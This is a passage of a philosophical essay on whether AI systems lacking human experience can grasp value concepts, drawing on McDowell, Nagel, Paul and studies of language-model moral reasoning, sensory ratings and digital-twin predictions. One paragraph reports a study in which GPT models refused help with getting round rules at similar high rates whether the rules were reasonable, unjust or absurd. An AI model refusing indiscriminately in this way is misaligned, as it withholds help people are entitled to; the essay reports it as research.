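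On the third account, the meaning of the word specifies only the general kind of feature that matters. For "tactful" this might be concern for other people's feelings. A finite set of particular features of that kind makes acts tactful, but the meaning of the word doesn't include the list. An outsider could find the list in principle. Roberts says that defenders of this account have to hold that an outsider is very unlikely to do so without making evaluations, because the features are too hard to detect directly. That claim is reasonable for a human observer but much less certain for a machine that has learned from billions of sentences.

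In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that there must be a pattern in how facts bear on moral verdicts. They begin with how new facts change a moral judgement. We hear that someone broke a promise, and think it was wrong. We learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide that it was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first opinion. Their opponents are particularists such as Jonathan Dancy, who deny that general principles connect such facts to moral verdicts.

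Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that people learn words such as "wrong" from a finite number of cases, then apply them to new ones and largely agree with each other. If the cases had nothing in common beyond the word, nobody could learn it this way. So the facts must contain a pattern that learners pick up, even if they can't put it into words.

A supporter of McDowell can answer that learners pick up cruelty itself, a real similarity between acts that only evaluators can see. McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. He held that training gives people shared inclinations to apply a concept to new cases in one way rather than another, and that nothing independent of those inclinations justifies the way they apply it.

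The two sides therefore disagree about what enables a learner to apply a value concept to new cases. If learners rely on a pattern in the facts, a machine might find it too. If they rely on shared human reactions, such as wincing at someone's humiliation, a machine without those reactions could agree with people about every past case and then misjudge the next one.

Dancy suggested that neural networks, which learn from examples without explicit rules, could help explain how people classify situations without principles. Marcello Guarini questioned this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* by presenting simple networks that classified moral cases. In his view, people who compare cases also try to state how the cases are alike, using standards short enough to take in at once. His networks are now mainly of historical interest because they were far simpler than language models,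 but they were an early attempt to settle part of the dispute by building a model.

### Shapelessness outside ethics

Väyrynen thinks that McDowell's supporters are probably describing something common to many concepts. "Painful", for example, is a psychological term, not an evaluative one, but it is hard to say what all painful things have in common without using that word or an equivalent. Biologists who study the forms of organisms have a similar difficulty. Removing a gene may not affect how a structure develops, because other genes do the same job, while removing a few cells may disrupt it badly. A description of genes and cells may therefore not identify what all instances of the structure share. Philosophers have had trouble defining even "horse" and "red" in other terms.

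Väyrynen was arguing about the nature of value, but his point also bears on machines. A machine can learn to recognise horses even though "horse" is hard to define, so the difficulty of defining "cruel" doesn't show that a machine can't recognise cruelty. Anyone who thinks it can't needs a reason specific to evaluation.

McDowell would have accepted the comparison with other concepts, since he held that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire when they learn the rule. But this makes his argument a weaker objection to machine understanding. If understanding arithmetic, like understanding ethics, requires immersion in a human practice, then either machines can get enough of that immersion from their training or they don't understand addition.

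Väyrynen adds that many value words have a fairly definite pattern once the context is clear. Redwood trees and bumblebees count as old at different ages, so a list of old things from every context seems to have no pattern, but within one context "old" just means above a certain age. "Selfish" may work in the same way. Suppose in some setting a person counts as selfish for preferring their own happiness to ten more units of happiness for others. An outsider could apply that test without disapproving of anyone.

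The outsider would still have to know that ten is the right number for that setting, and people disagree about such thresholds. They may base a threshold on how much they think someone can fairly keep, in which case the value judgment is in the threshold instead of the word. This is less of an obstacle than having no pattern at all, because the outsider could estimate the threshold from enough examples.

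### Tests of language models

Language models now provide evidence about how far a system without a human upbringing can extend value concepts. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), an overview of his research group's work, Seth Lazar writes that until about mid-2022 he thought it fanciful that any AI system would be able to do this. He now thinks the systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". In his group's first experiment, in 2025, models and people analysed twelve moral cases, and judges who did not know which analyses were which rated the models' at least as highly as the people's. When the researchers added irrelevant details to the cases, the models did worse relative to people.

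The group then built a much larger test of whether models can pick out what matters morally in a cluttered description. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 short cases and asked them to list every morally relevant feature. They then repeated the cases with an emotional but unrelated story in front, with irrelevant details mixed in, or after an unrelated conversation. A model that understands what matters should produce much the same list each time.

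The researchers measured how close the lists were in meaning, on a scale where identical lists score 1. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The clutter often changed how many features the models listed, but apparently not what the lists generally covered. A very small model, included as a check, did much worse, and some of its scores were no better than those for unrelated cases.

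Kilov and colleagues point out that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. A model that gave the same vague list for every case would pass a stability test without understanding any of the cases. The high scores show that clutter didn't distract the models much, but other evidence is needed to show that their lists were good.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant material can greatly affect models' moral choices. They put short emotional stories or pictures before the choices, some of which were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories, such as one about a foul smell, made a small model with three billion parameters more than 30% less likely on average to choose the moral action in easy cases. GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the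 study, showed no significant change when it judged other people's conduct.

The two studies are compatible, because Kilov and colleagues mostly tested more capable models and asked them to list features, not to choose. Such distraction also doesn't show that a model lacks moral concepts, since irrelevant details sway people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

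### How good the answers are

*MoReBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas designed to measure the quality of moral reasoning. In one, a person must decide whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked as a kindness. Experts, most of whom had doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning and gave each a weight. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. In the original study, models met roughly 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those for weighing considerations against one another.

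Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, rescored the answers of 13 models and got overall scores of 63% to 75%. They argued that these scores understate what the models know, because the experts had written lists of criteria while the models had written essays, and a sensible essay leaves things out. So they had seven models write criteria for 100 dilemmas, as the experts had, and measured how much of the experts' content these criteria included.

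| Model | Score for its essays | Share of experts' criteria in its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The best model covered 89% of what the experts thought important, but the last four models in the table, which are small and much weaker in general, did nearly as well. Either knowledge of what tends to matter in a dilemma is widespread among language models, or the task is easy for anything that can write a long list. In both cases, the 89% measures how many relevant considerations a model can name and is only weak evidence of how well it weighs them.

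The models' lists also included points that the experts missed. Zhu and Lazar compared the lists of 11 models with the experts' lists on 100 dilemmas, and counted 5,748 points that only a model made and 2,542 that only an expert made. Many of the models' extra points were general advice about how to reason, but 47 concerned humiliation or shame, compared with 4 of the experts' extra points. The experts more often mentioned effects on careers, relationships and institutions.

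Zhu and Lazar also thought that many of the experts' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. Two language models rewrote 44% of them in more general terms, and the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of lists, since general criteria are easier to meet. When an expert and a model had made nearly the same point, the expert's version was often harder to satisfy because it included wording such as "honestly" or "suitable and humane". These terms also express value concepts, and a criterion without them may no longer test whether an answer applies those concepts.

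A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. Lazar says that there is no human baseline, but experts did write their best answers to 30 of the dilemmas for *MoReBench*, in about 500 words each. These answers averaged 0.53 to 0.55 by the benchmark's formula. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, but it suggests that models which score 70% are not obviously worse than the people who set the test.

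Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single case, at least one presented in text, is "either solved or solvable". He is less satisfied with how models apply rules. In another study, his group asked models for help in getting round rules. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether the rules were reasonable, unjust or absurd. Claude and Gemini models distinguished between the rules better. Lazar blames the companies' training rather than any inability to recognise an unjust rule, so the result may reflect the gap between judging and acting.

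### Whether the judgements fit together

A person who understands why something matters should normally prefer more of it to less. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences follow this pattern. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome, ordered from least to most desirable. A ladder about religious freedom, for instance, might start with people who can only pray in secret and end with people who can worship openly anywhere. The models chose between each rung and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair.

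A model with coherent preferences should never choose a higher rung less often than a lower one against the same alternative. If it chooses the seven rungs, from lowest to highest, 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times out of 20, it fails because it chose the fifth rung less often than the fourth. The score is the percentage of sequences with no such reversal.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%, when it reasoned before answering. Several other models scored above 70%, and the average was 59.5%. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant, scored 10.1%. Reasoning first often helped, and raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% to 58.6%.

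The test is strict, since one small dip fails a sequence. Most sequences did rise overall. The models also understood the ladders. When they compared two rungs directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. They were less reliable when they had to use that knowledge to compare a rung with something else. Lazar concedes that people are rarely coherent either, so a score below 100% doesn't distinguish models from people.

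Scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom, at around 40%, and highest for outcomes about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from. Lazar offers another hypothesis, that models are less coherent about subjects unlike those in their later training, but his group has not yet tested it. If Ajayi and colleagues are right, the low scores partly reflect disagreement among people about how to extend a value, in which case there is no single correct way for a model to extend it.

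### What the results do to McDowell's argument

Language models can apply value concepts to cases they have never seen, largely as people do. For situations that someone has described in words, this has mostly disproved the earlier, reasonable prediction that a system without human reactions would match the old examples but go wrong on new ones.

McDowell's outsider has a list of cruel acts described in neutral terms and has to continue it without any grasp of the evaluative outlook. A language model, by contrast, learns from people's evaluative language. It has processed many passages in which someone calls an act cruel, gives a reason, disputes the reason, or apologises. The reasons contain words such as "humiliated" and "spiteful", so the model learns "cruel" together with related value concepts. Lazar thinks models acquire some deep moral understanding simply by learning to predict such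 text. Because models learn from evaluative text, their success with these concepts is consistent with McDowell's claim that nobody can master them from non-evaluative facts alone. In this respect a model is closer to Williams's anthropologist, who learns from what insiders say, although it remains an open question whether learning from their text makes the model a participant.

The wording of the test cases also helped the models somewhat, because Kilov and colleagues kept only cases that scored highly enough on a dictionary of morally charged words. Even in plainer language, whoever writes a case has already decided what to include. Lazar makes a similar point, that whoever reduces a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. A story about the brother's teasing would mention that the woman's new employer was in the room, but not the colour of the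 curtains. Lazar's group has started to test models on video, which includes far more irrelevant detail, but it does not yet have human scores for comparison.

A direct test of McDowell's claim would use a system that had never encountered evaluative language. Researchers would describe many acts to it in neutral terms, label each one "cruel" or "not cruel" without explanation, and then ask it to label new ones. Success would be strong evidence that cruel acts share a pattern an outsider can find. Failure would be weaker evidence that no such pattern exists, because the system might only have needed more examples. The test would be hard to construct because ordinary descriptions of how people treat each other are full of evaluative words like "insult", "betray" and "comfort".

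Existing models don't refute shapelessness. When a model is given a neutral description of the brother's imitation, the numbers that make up the model determine whether it answers "cruel", so in a sense they specify a way of sorting acts without using any value concept. But a complete description of a person's neurons would also specify how that person sorts acts, and McDowell didn't deny that people's judgements have physical causes. He doubted that someone without the concept could see why the acts belong together, and nobody could see that by reading a model's numbers.

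So McDowell may still be right that cruel acts have nothing in common that a neutral observer could see. This matters less to people building AI systems than it once seemed to, because their systems don't have to learn as neutral observers. A more pressing problem is how a model will judge practices that people have not yet discussed, since it has no evaluative language about those practices to learn from.

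## What having the experience adds

Language models learn the word "cruel" from text written by people who know how humiliation feels. The models may use the word correctly without ever having felt anything, much as someone who has never been to sea can use the word "seasick". Philosophers disagree about what someone without the experience lacks. For human values, it also matters whether lacking the experience leads to mistakes about what is good or bad for people.

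### The bat and the colour scientist

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats are presumably conscious, but they perceive much of the world by echolocation, making high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes. Nagel could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down all day, but this told him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. He wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought facts about bat brains would not tell him.

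Nagel thought that one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough for one to take up the other's point of view. By this standard, a machine very unlike us could not know what any human experience is like. Yet Nagel believed that bats feel some form of pain, fear and hunger, although he could not conceive of how these feel to a bat. So even an observer who cannot conceive of how a bat's fear feels can know that the bat wants to escape from a cat.

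In 1982, Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour, including what happens in people's brains when they look at a ripe tomato. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees a tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. She already knew all the physical facts, so he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later abandoned this conclusion, but many philosophers still agree that Mary learns something.

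Suppose that another Mary has never felt pain but knows every physical fact about it, including what people say about it, which injuries they fear most, and how many broken fingers someone would accept to avoid passing a kidney stone. If Jackson's original argument is right, she still does not know what pain is like. However, she would never make a wrong prediction about people in pain, because their behavior is among the physical facts she knows. The argument therefore can't show that a missing experience leads to errors. Only an observer who also lacks some of the facts will make errors. Every real observer lacks some, and having felt pain might supply information that would otherwise be hard to collect.

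One might object that pain is bad mainly because of how it feels, so Mary misses what matters most. She is like a postwoman who delivers letters in a language she can't read. The postwoman knows that some letters upset people because of their contents, and she can learn that the ones with black borders usually do. She may become very good at judging how bad the news is from the envelope or the reader's face, but she can't tell when the envelope is plain and the reader hides his feelings. Similarly, an observer who has never felt pain might judge it well when people describe or show it, but badly when they don't.

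### Whether Mary learns a fact

The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis agreed that seeing the tomato changes Mary, but denied that she learns a new fact. Lewis thought she gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise red. She could not get this ability from lectures, just as nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a physics book. Lewis added that experience is only the usual way to get the ability. In principle, a precise enough brain operation could give it to Mary while she was still in her room.

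Being able to imagine an experience helps in judging what is good or bad for people. Someone who has had toothache can imagine having it during a job interview and roughly estimate how bad that would be. A system that couldn't imagine toothache couldn't use this kind of simulation, but it might make the same estimate from what people have written about toothache and interviews.

Earl Conee objected to the ability account with the example of Martha, who is good at visualising shades between the ones she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but has heard that it is midway between two reds she knows. She can imagine it, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like. Michael Tye described the opposite case, in which someone looking at a very specific shade knows what it is like at that moment, but may be unable to imagine or recognise it a minute later. If these examples are right,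 knowing what red is like is not the same as having Lewis's abilities.

Conee himself held that Mary becomes acquainted with red, as a traveller becomes acquainted with a city she has only read about. Others think she comes to know an old fact in a new way, like someone who knew that Cicero was an orator and now learns that Tully, the same man, was one. The choice between these views matters a great deal for theories of the mind but much less for what outsiders can know about values, because none of them implies that Mary, while in her room, was wrong about how much people like red or what they would pay for a red coat.

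### Valuing an experience in advance

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that lacking an experience can matter for values, at least when people make decisions for themselves. Someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, doesn't know what it tastes like, so she can't use her imagination to judge whether she would enjoy it. Having a first child teaches a person what that is like, and may also change what she cares about. Paul calls an experience that does both "transformative".

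In the standard theory of rational choice, a person works out the expected value of an option by adding up the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability:

EV = Σ P(o) × V(o)

Paul objects that a childless woman can't assign a value, V(o), to parenthood, because that value depends on what parenthood will be like for her. Paul allows exceptions, since nobody needs to be attacked by a shark to know that it would be bad. The difficulty arises for experiences that might turn out wonderful or dreadful.

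Richard Pettigrew and other critics reply that the woman can treat the value of parenthood as another uncertainty. Suppose 60% of people like her come to value it at 10 and 40% at −5, on a scale where her present life is 0. The expected value of having a child is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. She can get these proportions from other people's reports without knowing what parenthood is like.

Paul thinks that a woman who decides whether to have a child by relying on figures about other people gives up something important, because those figures replace her own view of her future. That is a reason for her not to hand the decision to a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine's estimate would be inaccurate. Before she has a child, the woman is also an outsider to the values she would have as a parent. A system trained on thousands of parents' accounts may have better evidence about those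 values than she does.

The change in what she cares about raises a separate difficulty. If she now cares most about quiet and travel, parenthood may be worth −5 by her present values and 10 by the values she would have later. Knowing what parenthood is like would not settle which values should count, so a machine without the experience is no worse off on this question than a parent.

### What people born blind know about appearance

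People who lack an experience provide some evidence of how well an observer with ordinary, incomplete information can manage without it, which the philosophical arguments don't show. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Such a person might learn to say marigolds are yellow but believe yellow is a texture.

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) examines what blind people do learn. The researchers gave the names of 30 animals to 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults, who sorted the animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers then used which animals each person put together to calculate how closely the piles agreed. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

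| Animals sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The blind participants knew a lot about shape and texture, and their sorting by shape did not differ significantly from that of sighted people. They did much worse with colour, the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted people described a pile of white animals in a word or two, but their descriptions of shapes were long and inconsistent. If blind people learned mainly by remembering sighted people's descriptions, they should have done best with colour.

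Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers. Colour is harder to infer this way, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. Locke's explanation is also possible, since blind people can learn about shape by touch but have no direct experience of colour.

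The blind participants' mistakes fit the idea that they infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30% said the same of elephants, while nearly all sighted participants correctly chose skin. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot, which lacks the long neck and legs of the other two. Inference sometimes helped. Blind participants were more likely than sighted participants to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

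A later study suggests that blind people's understanding of colour goes deeper than their knowledge of particular colours, which is close to the reverse of what Locke expected. In Kim, Aheimer and colleagues' *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to know that bananas are yellow, but they also judged that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and could explain why. According to Barratt's description of the study for the British Psychological Society, they could make such inferences about new objects from the category alone. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, told the National Eye Institute for *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people "conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts".

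Colours also have emotional associations, which are a little closer to values. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with this condition link colours to emotions much as others do, and attributes the similarity to language and general knowledge. But they do see some colours, so they may be extending their own experience, as Martha does with cherry red. Blindness is a more demanding test. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind since early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. They seem to have learned the direction of the association from talk better than its strength. If the same happened with values, an outsider would know that something is bad but underestimate how bad.

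### Judging pain without having felt it

A rare inherited condition, congenital insensitivity to pain, leaves people almost unable to feel pain from birth. In *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the blogger Neurocritic describes an experiment with twelve such patients. Prolonged pinpricks, hard pressure, and temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius caused them no discomfort. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer asked how well these patients could judge pain in others.

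The patients first rated how much imaginary situations would hurt other people, on a scale from 1 to 10. The situations included a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients' ratings did not differ from a control group's. In a second test they saw people's facial expressions, and were about as likely as the control group to conclude that someone was in pain.

They then watched video clips of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a gymnast falling from a bar. The clips contained no visible or audible sign that the person was in pain. The patients rated these injuries as significantly less painful than the control group did, and found the clips less unpleasant to watch. They also disagreed more with one another.

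This resembles the postwoman's case. The patients judged pain well from a verbal description or a face, but worse from the injury alone. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings, rated the pain higher for both the accidents and the faces. Empathy made no such difference in the control group. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people can recognise and sympathise with a pain they have never felt, but that without emotional cues they may greatly underestimate it unless they have enough empathy to compensate.

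In 2009, Danziger's group followed up by scanning the brains of patients who had never felt pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that the patients' insula and cingulate cortex responded when they saw painful scenes, as these areas do when other people feel pain or see someone in pain. The British Psychological Society adds that higher empathy scores went with more activity in areas used to take another person's perspective, but only in the patients. Danziger and his colleagues thought the patients might be using the emotional side of perspective taking to make up for what they could not simulate.

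These comparisons have a serious limit when applied to machines. Blind people and people who can't feel pain each lack one kind of experience but share the rest of human life. Someone who can't feel pain may know fear, grief and exhaustion well, and can use them to imagine what pain is like for others. A system without any feelings would have no such experiences to draw on. On the other hand, it could have read far more of what people have written about pain than any patient has. So the studies show that a person can understand a good deal about an experience without having had it, but not how much a system could understand without any experience at all. They are also small, with 12 patients in one and 20 blind people in another.

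### What language models know about the senses

Researchers can directly test a system that has no senses. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues had four language models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales, with the same instructions given to human raters. Seven scales covered qualities such as how good or bad a thing is and how exciting it is. Six covered how much people experience it through a particular sense, such as how much they experience flowers by smelling, and included sensations inside the body. The last five covered actions with parts of the body.

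The models' ratings matched people's most closely on what is good and bad. On this scale the correlation with average human ratings was 0.93 for GPT-4 and 0.90 for GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone. GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people and found no sign, on any of the seven general scales, that GPT-4's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's would. The same was true for four of the six senses but only two of the five parts of the body. The other three models fell short of this standard on every sense and every part of the body.

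Sensations inside the body are especially relevant to values, because they include pain and hunger. On the scale for these sensations, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 1.84 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other. For GPT-4, which also has no body, the gap was only 0.11.

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales connected with vision. They treat this as evidence that images help, but acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of images from other changes to the models. Other results give reason to doubt that images explain the whole improvement. Gemini, which was trained on images, did slightly worse on sensations inside the body than PaLM, which was not. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4 overall, so perhaps newer models simply get more out of text.

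These models are now several generations old, and more recent work suggests that part of the gap lay in how they answered. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images, on human ratings. Before this training, the model's ratings for vision barely correlated with people's (−0.08), so the ability to process images did not guarantee good answers about seeing. Across 1,572 test concepts, the training raised a measure of how similarly the model and people arrange concepts by their sensory and bodily features from 0.19 to 0.72.

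The training gave the model examples of what people with senses had reported, but no new senses. Some of the knowledge transferred. A version trained on Dutch ratings scored 0.58 on English concepts, and improved on bodily actions although its training had covered only the senses. But a version trained to answer questions about the same kind of material barely improved at giving ratings. So the training may have taught the model as much about using the rating scale as about the senses.

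Rating a word is also easier than thinking of the relevant features without help. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 language models to repeat two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept. For abstract words, people mention bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. The study found a large and consistent difference between people and all the models. But it also found features corresponding to sensations, inner states and social matters inside Google's Gemma models. These models had evidently learned something about these aspects of concepts, even if their lists did not resemble people's.

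### Which mistakes to expect

Language models did better on the scale from good to bad than on almost anything else, though they should have done badly on it if a system needed to have had experiences to know which ones are good or bad for people. A high correlation across thousands of words shows mainly that a system gets the broad differences right, such as that funerals are worse than holidays, and it could still be wrong about finer ones. The blind participants who gave hippos fur knew a lot about mammals in general, and a system might likewise know that skin complaints are unpleasant but not realise that an itch under a plaster cast can be worse than a dull ache. People have written about itching casts, so a model may well get this example right, but mistakes are more likely with experiences that people seldom describe.

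The results on listing properties suggest that a system might also fail to mention how things feel unless someone asks. A model advising a patient might give the success rate of an operation but omit the weeks of nausea. There is some evidence against this for moral questions, where the models Zhu and Lazar tested mentioned humiliation and shame more often than human experts did.

The patients who can't feel pain underrated suffering that nobody expressed, which is the mistake that matters most for values. Their results give no reason to expect a language model to make this mistake when it reads about an injury, because the patients judged written situations normally. The danger is greater for a system that watches people, such as one that monitors a hospital ward through a camera. Some people on the ward can't speak, and others hide what they feel, like the woman who laughed in front of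 her employer when her brother's imitation humiliated her.

The rating studies would not have detected this mistake. Xu and colleagues measured whether models ranked words in the same order as people did, and a model that rated every injury three points too low would still have ranked the injuries correctly. Wu and colleagues compared the ratings themselves, but for how strong sensations are, not how bad they are. A better test would show a model the accident clips without faces or cries and compare its average pain rating with that of people who have been hurt.

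## What systems trained on human data have learned about people

Ratings of words and injuries test what a system knows about people in general. To help one particular woman, a system also needs to predict what she will choose, and several research groups have measured how well systems trained on human data make such predictions. Even excellent predictions would not show whether such a system still sees people from the outside, but studies of how language models work internally provide some evidence about this.

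### Choices in psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers built it by further training an existing model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. The experiments range from risk-taking and learning from rewards to moral dilemmas, according to *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, an article from Helmholtz Munich, the institute that developed Centaur. The researchers described every experiment in words. Centaur reads the instructions and the choices a participant has made so far, then predicts the next choice.

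Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur consistently made better predictions, even about people whose choices had not been in its training data. It also predicted behavior reasonably well in experiments that gave a familiar task a different story, changed its structure or came from a new field.

One of their examples shows how such predictions can lead to an explanation. People chose between two products after seeing what four experts of unequal reliability thought of each. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, used the data to generate a rule that people choose the product more experts like and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted the choices better than the strategies in the original study, but it scored 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5, where lower is better. The researchers then looked at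 choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of them, people had gone against the majority and sided with a more reliable expert. A new rule that weighed both the majority view and the experts' reliability scored 71.7. In Weber's terms, Centaur's predictions gave the researchers a reliable regularity, but they still had to find the reasoning that made sense of it.

Binz and his colleagues hope to turn Centaur into a unified theory of the mind, but critics doubt that it can become one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a match in behaviour shows that a model and a person think alike, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that prediction has limits as an explanation of cognition. Different mechanisms can produce the same choices, just as different combinations of wants and mistakes can. The developers also compared Centaur's internal activity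 with human brain scans, and found that it predicted the scans better after the extra training. In their analysis of people reading sentences, however, the improvement was tiny and barely statistically significant, and the scans came from only five people.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) makes the more concrete criticism that Centaur is much better at predicting people than at behaving like them. When Centaur predicts someone's next choice, it can pick up their habits from all their earlier ones, but when it plays alone, it has only its own choices to go on. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not among the experiments in Centaur's extra training, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Playing alone, Centaur made far more errors than people do, such as following a rule after it had changed or abandoning one that still worked. A model designed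 for the test also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. A system might similarly predict the woman's next letter from her last ten, but write an unconvincing series of letters from nothing.

### Predicting one person's answers

Centaur's training data contain little about who the participants were. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate 1,052 American adults individually. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. The researchers gave a language model some of this material about each participant and told it to answer as that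 person would, withholding the answer it had to predict. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's answers were.

The first version of the study became known for a "relative accuracy" of 85% on the survey, meaning that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as the people matched their own. The table gives absolute results from a revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model.

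| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers that matched | Average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The most common or average answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

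The best simulation has a relative accuracy of about 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer already achieves about 75%, so relative accuracy overstates how much a system has learned about individuals. Even so, using the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between that uniform guess and how consistently people repeat their own answers. Participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, and the answer to about four in ten could be inferred from what they said. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

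Giving the simulations more information about a person did not improve their predictions in the economic games, which test how far people share money with strangers or trust them. No simulation was reliably more accurate than guessing the average answer, and those with the most information were slightly worse than those with only demographic facts at telling generous players from selfish ones. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a system given a woman's own account of herself may predict well what she would say about fairness but poorly how she would act.

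Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave such simulations, often called digital twins, a harder test. They used an existing dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions. Twins built from these data had been about 72% accurate in an earlier test, or 88% in relative terms, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and political donations, and compared participants with their twins on 164 outcomes.

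They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated how well differences between the twins matched differences between the people.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
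| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the twins 500 answers made them barely more accurate than giving them 14 facts such as age, income and religion. The answers did help the twins tell people apart, but the correlation of 0.20 is weak, about the same as the one between height and intelligence. These results come from GPT-4.1, but newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

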